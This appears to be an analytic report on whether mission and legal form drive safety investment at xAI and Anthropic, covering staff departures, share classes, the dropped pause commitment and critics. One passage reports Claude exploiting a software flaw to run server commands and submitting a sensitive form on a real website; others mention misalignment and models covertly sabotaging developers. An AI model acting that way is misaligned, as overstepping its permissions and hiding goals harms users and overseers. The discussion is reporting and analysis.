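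In early December 2025, three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. Later that month xAI merged its image-editing tools into the social platform X, and users produced a very large number of sexualized pictures of real people. The company then began recruiting for its safety team. One advertised job involved detecting abuse, spam and threats to children, which is valuable work but does little to reduce catastrophic risk.

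SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Within days Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure, and Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six of the 12 founders gone. The rest, apart from Musk, left later. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had also left since the acquisition, through layoffs, firings and resignations. About 60 people who worked on image and video generation lost their jobs in one week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The departures extended well beyond safety staff, so they don't show that SpaceX singled out safety. No later count of the safety team is public.

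Former employees told The Verge that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. They spoke anonymously, and some may have left on bad terms. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganization for "speed of execution". MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports that he answered criticism of xAI's safety record by saying that safety is everyone's job. xAI did not answer the Post's questions.

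A count of job titles would miss safety work spread across a company, as it might at OpenAI. But if everyone at xAI did some safety work, there should be traces, such as published tests or research. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. xAI does have a safety framework, in which it promises to take catastrophic risks seriously and states that the document complies with a California law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025). The company therefore had a legal reason to write a framework, regardless of its own legal form.

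Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a leadership position, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to its leaders. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions, according to Claims Journal. These are one side's allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI risks.

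Kim and the former employees disagree about Musk. If Kim is right, Musk wanted safety work but did not get it because a manager under him had other priorities. If the former employees are right, Musk chose to run xAI with hardly any safeguards after warning for years about extinction. Either way, his stated fears led to little investment in safety. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had built up a group of researchers who shared their concern and kept working on it after the company changed hands.

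### Whether wealth, age or ownership explains the contrast

Comparing Google DeepMind and xAI suggests that a special legal form does not by itself produce safety investment, and that a founding concern with safety can sustain some investment without such a form. But the two companies differ in many other ways.

Google's wealth is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI changed its legal form twice to raise money, while DeepMind could rely on a parent company with very profitable products and its own chips. A rich conventional owner may protect a research budget better than a nonprofit that has to keep finding new investors. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Meta is also very rich and has published far less safety research. xAI also had enough money to hire safety researchers. Assuming each costs $1 million a year, 30 of them would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.01% of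 the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued the company.

Reputation explains more, because Google sells to businesses and governments that expect reliable products, and a scandal could damage its search and advertising business. xAI sold Grok partly on its lack of restraint, and this attracted users. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures showing that daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, than in the same days of December. This difference in customers could explain the gap in ordinary product safeguards even if mission had no effect. It explains less well why Google studies deception by future AI systems, since few of its customers have asked for that research, although the work may help Google recruit scientists.

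xAI's youth is a fair excuse for its first year and a poor one after that. Anthropic published seven safety works in 2023, two years after its founding. xAI published none in 2025, when it was the same age. Anthropic's founders had experience in safety research and hired people like themselves, so the comparison favors mission over age as an explanation. xAI was also trying to catch up with older rivals, and former employees complained that it never got past that stage. A company in that position might have neglected safety at any age.

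A few people control each company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes in its parent company, but Musk is more closely involved in running xAI. In 2025 he sometimes slept at its offices and promoted a measure of how many seconds users spent talking to Grok. With an owner so involved, a directors' duty to balance interests has little force, because outside directors are unlikely to overrule him and small shareholders are unlikely to sue. xAI never had a nonprofit or a trust that could appoint its board. Its record is therefore evidence only against benefit status, the weakest of the special forms, and doesn't show what a stronger form would have done under the same owner.

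## Anthropic's safety commitments as its business grew

Anthropic is the most favorable case for the view that mission and legal form protect safety work. Its founders left OpenAI over safety and still run the company, which is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most of its board. xAI had only the weakest of the special legal forms, and one owner dominated it. If commercial pressure can weaken Anthropic's safety commitments, other developers' arrangements probably offer less protection.

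That pressure grew in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). In a further filing, dated November 2, Anthropic reported that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144% to 47% (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing to pay its suppliers, regardless of who controls its board.

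### Who can overrule whom

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who at Anthropic can say no when its mission and commercial interests conflict. The answer depends on the five classes of common stock that Anthropic describes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how most of these classes work.

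| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
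| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide, and Anthropic can't dilute that share by issuing more stock. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Together these shares make up about a tenth of the company, so the founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. This kind of control is common among conventional companies. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

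The trust's majority on the seven-member board is less secure than it appears in the table. According to the Associated Press, the trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. As a result, neither the trust nor the founders can choose a majority of the board alone.

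The trust had more power before the offering. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a charter that let the trust elect four of the seven directors without anyone's consent. But one of those four seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties, so management could win a vote that split the other six directors equally. The founders had no extra votes then. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new share class was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

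Outside investors can't vote to stop Anthropic's safety work as long as the founders want to fund it. Investors who wanted to halve the safety budget could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes, and Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that their votes will generally not affect any outcome.

The protection is much weaker if the founders themselves want the cut. The trustees don't set budgets. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. The trustees could fill their three seats with people who opposed the cut, but would still need the seventh director's vote.

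Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote. Their shares give them a financial reason to favor growth. But many also care about the mission, and about half take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to donate, so they might side with the trust.

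If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast their special vote, that vote follows the split in the public's Class A votes. Outside investors would then have the most influence when the founders were divided, perhaps over whether to slow down.

The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

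A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but the prospect of a job there could make them less willing to confront its managers.

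Anthropic's new structure restrains investors but gives its leading executives more power than before, although Tallarita had argued for limits on both groups. Because the company's legal form now protects its mission mainly by protecting the founders, the effects of mission and legal form are even harder to separate.

### What Anthropic discloses about its safety work

None of these voting rights guarantees a minimum budget for safety. Journalists have used the prospectus to report how much Anthropic spends on computing, how much of that goes to serving customers, and how many people it employs, but those figures do not separate safety from other work. The estimate that safety took 6% of research computing came from a different document, which Anthropic published in September.

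Anthropic has published a report on its public purpose and plans to issue one every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress toward five goals, or "pillars". Two concern safety: solving the technical problems, and making safe practice universal and backed by law. These two take up half of the 12 pages of assessment. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits.

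All five goals describe how the world should be, so progress toward them doesn't reliably show how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company could double its safety staff and still leave the technical problems unsolved. It could also cut that staff and report progress on prosperity because more people were using Claude. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cites faster reports on an Ebola outbreak, a survey of 81,000 users, and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found with Claude. These examples show what people do with Claude or want from it, but don't measure the staff or money the company devotes to safety.

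The report's table of contents lists one contribution from outside management, a closing commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are independent of managers and investors, but their commentary is not an audit, and they help choose the board whose work they are judging.

Anthropic's other publications are more informative about the work itself. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Much of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, but considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. The admission was awkward because the company published it three months before a stock market listing.

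Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on October 9, 17 days before it filed the prospectus. In one type of case, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic had briefed the White House and the agencies, so the news might have come out anyway. Even so, finding and investigating the cases required staff, and publishing them could have worried investors.

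### The promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it committed to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

A binding commitment to pause until safeguards are ready gives a company a commercial reason to hire safety staff. Suppose a new model needs safeguards that take 100 person-months to build. A team of 10 would finish in 10 months and a team of 20 in five, so the larger team would bring the model to market five months sooner. If the company is allowed to go ahead before the safeguards are ready, it no longer needs a larger team to avoid a delay.

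OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their commitments. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have a safety mission and a special legal form, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of conventional corporations. All four developers weakened their commitments, which suggests that competition mattered more than mission or form. Anthropic arguably had stronger commitments to weaken, because its earlier policy scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks.

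Anthropic's leaders could have dropped the commitment while still worrying about catastrophe. In Gan's model of the AI race, rivals slow down only partly when one company does, so a pause by a single developer achieves little. Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company with no concern about catastrophe would also refuse to pause alone, so the decision doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders are still worried.

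Anthropic still sets itself safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026, the month it gave up the pause commitment, it set a goal of developing its own method for finding jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards) by January 1, 2027. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties run from April to September. Meeting the goal required real safety work, but Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, and missing the deadline would not have stopped a release.

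Anthropic can also change its rules between reports. Since the previous risk report, it had updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but if it can do so without outside approval, the policy depends on its continued willingness to be bound.

### Costs Anthropic accepted

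Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic accepted significant costs twice in the first half of 2026.

The first was in its dispute with the Pentagon, which demanded permission for any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At stake was a contract worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was potentially much more expensive because it threatened the company's business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

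The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk business for a principle. It is weaker evidence about the effect of legal form, because OpenAI signed an agreement while under nonprofit control. It also reveals little about safety budgets, since the dispute was over how the military could use the model. And Anthropic could have lost staff by accepting the terms, as Google lost the safety researcher Alex Turner when it signed.

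In April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The company gave them access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

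Most customers therefore waited about two months, and Anthropic probably lost some sales. The delay also helped the business, because it gave large organizations a reason to work closely with Anthropic and made it less likely that hackers would use the model in an attack that the public would blame on the company. Anthropic has kept releasing models quickly since then. Its *Announcements* lists new versions of its two most capable models on November 9, the day before the company began presenting its shares to investors.

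Anthropic has also spent money on AI policy, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency about AI risks and against overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic denies that it supports these policies for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. They could still help it compete if they require rivals to adopt costly safeguards that Anthropic already has.

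The largest commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Lichtenberg reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Together with employees' donations, these pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

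The fund is much less independent than the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The fund's shares carry no votes, and because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, investors bear the cost only as it gives money away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

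Little of this money is likely to count as safety investment. Anthropic's examples of how to use it are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company keeps its safety research in the main business because, it says, this work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit.

### The dispute over Anthropic's record

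On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, now heads the nonprofit. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

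The prospectus supports part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI. A company that believed self-improving AI could be catastrophic might still build it first if it thought its rivals would be more reckless, but an ordinary company chasing the same market would follow the same plan.

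Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic plays down the danger in the prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Lichtenberg instead highlights its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a short warning can meet legal requirements while the document as a whole still gives the impression of a normal company.

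Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic understates how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. If so, the prospectus is misleading about the company's priorities as well as the danger. A company selling shares has reason to reassure investors about both, so the document's tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic divides its staff and computing power.

The signers and the AI Safety Index also apply different standards. Anthropic ranks first in the index, but its grade for existential safety is only a D+. It can therefore invest more in safety than its competitors and still fall far short of what its critics think necessary. Testing whether mission predicts investment requires comparing Anthropic with its competitors, whereas the signers' statement is mainly about whether anyone should be building these systems in this way.

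Anthropic replies that it must stay at the frontier to influence how others develop AI. Altman's promise to outside evaluators, which followed a similar one from Anthropic, is some evidence of that influence. But Anthropic's original pause commitment did not stop OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening theirs. The argument is hard to test against safety budgets, because a company can use it to justify almost any amount of spending on more capable models.

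### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also argues that safety attracts customers, as it does in Tsoy's model of the AI market. Daniela Amodei writes on the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* that building safe AI is not "a competitive differentiator", but her point is that safety is necessary for people to benefit from AI.

If safety attracts customers, even a company that cared only about profit would spend on it, as in the earlier invented example. The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety could therefore reflect its mission, customer demand or both.

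The type of safety research Anthropic does is only weak evidence of whether it does the work for its mission or its business, because even research on catastrophic risk can have a commercial use. Few customers would pay specifically for studies of whether a model might secretly work against its developer, which suggests that Anthropic does them for its mission. But Anthropic also wants its models to help build their successors, and a model that quietly sabotaged that work would damage the business.

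Better evidence would come from safety work that continued after it stopped helping sales. Kreps describes a possible case in which Chinese models that answer almost anything draw users away, and American developers must decide whether to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic could afford to keep its safeguards. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, while the computing it used for safety in the first half of 2026 cost an estimated $270 million to $360 million. If it cut that spending in the coming year, a lack of money probably wouldn't be the reason.
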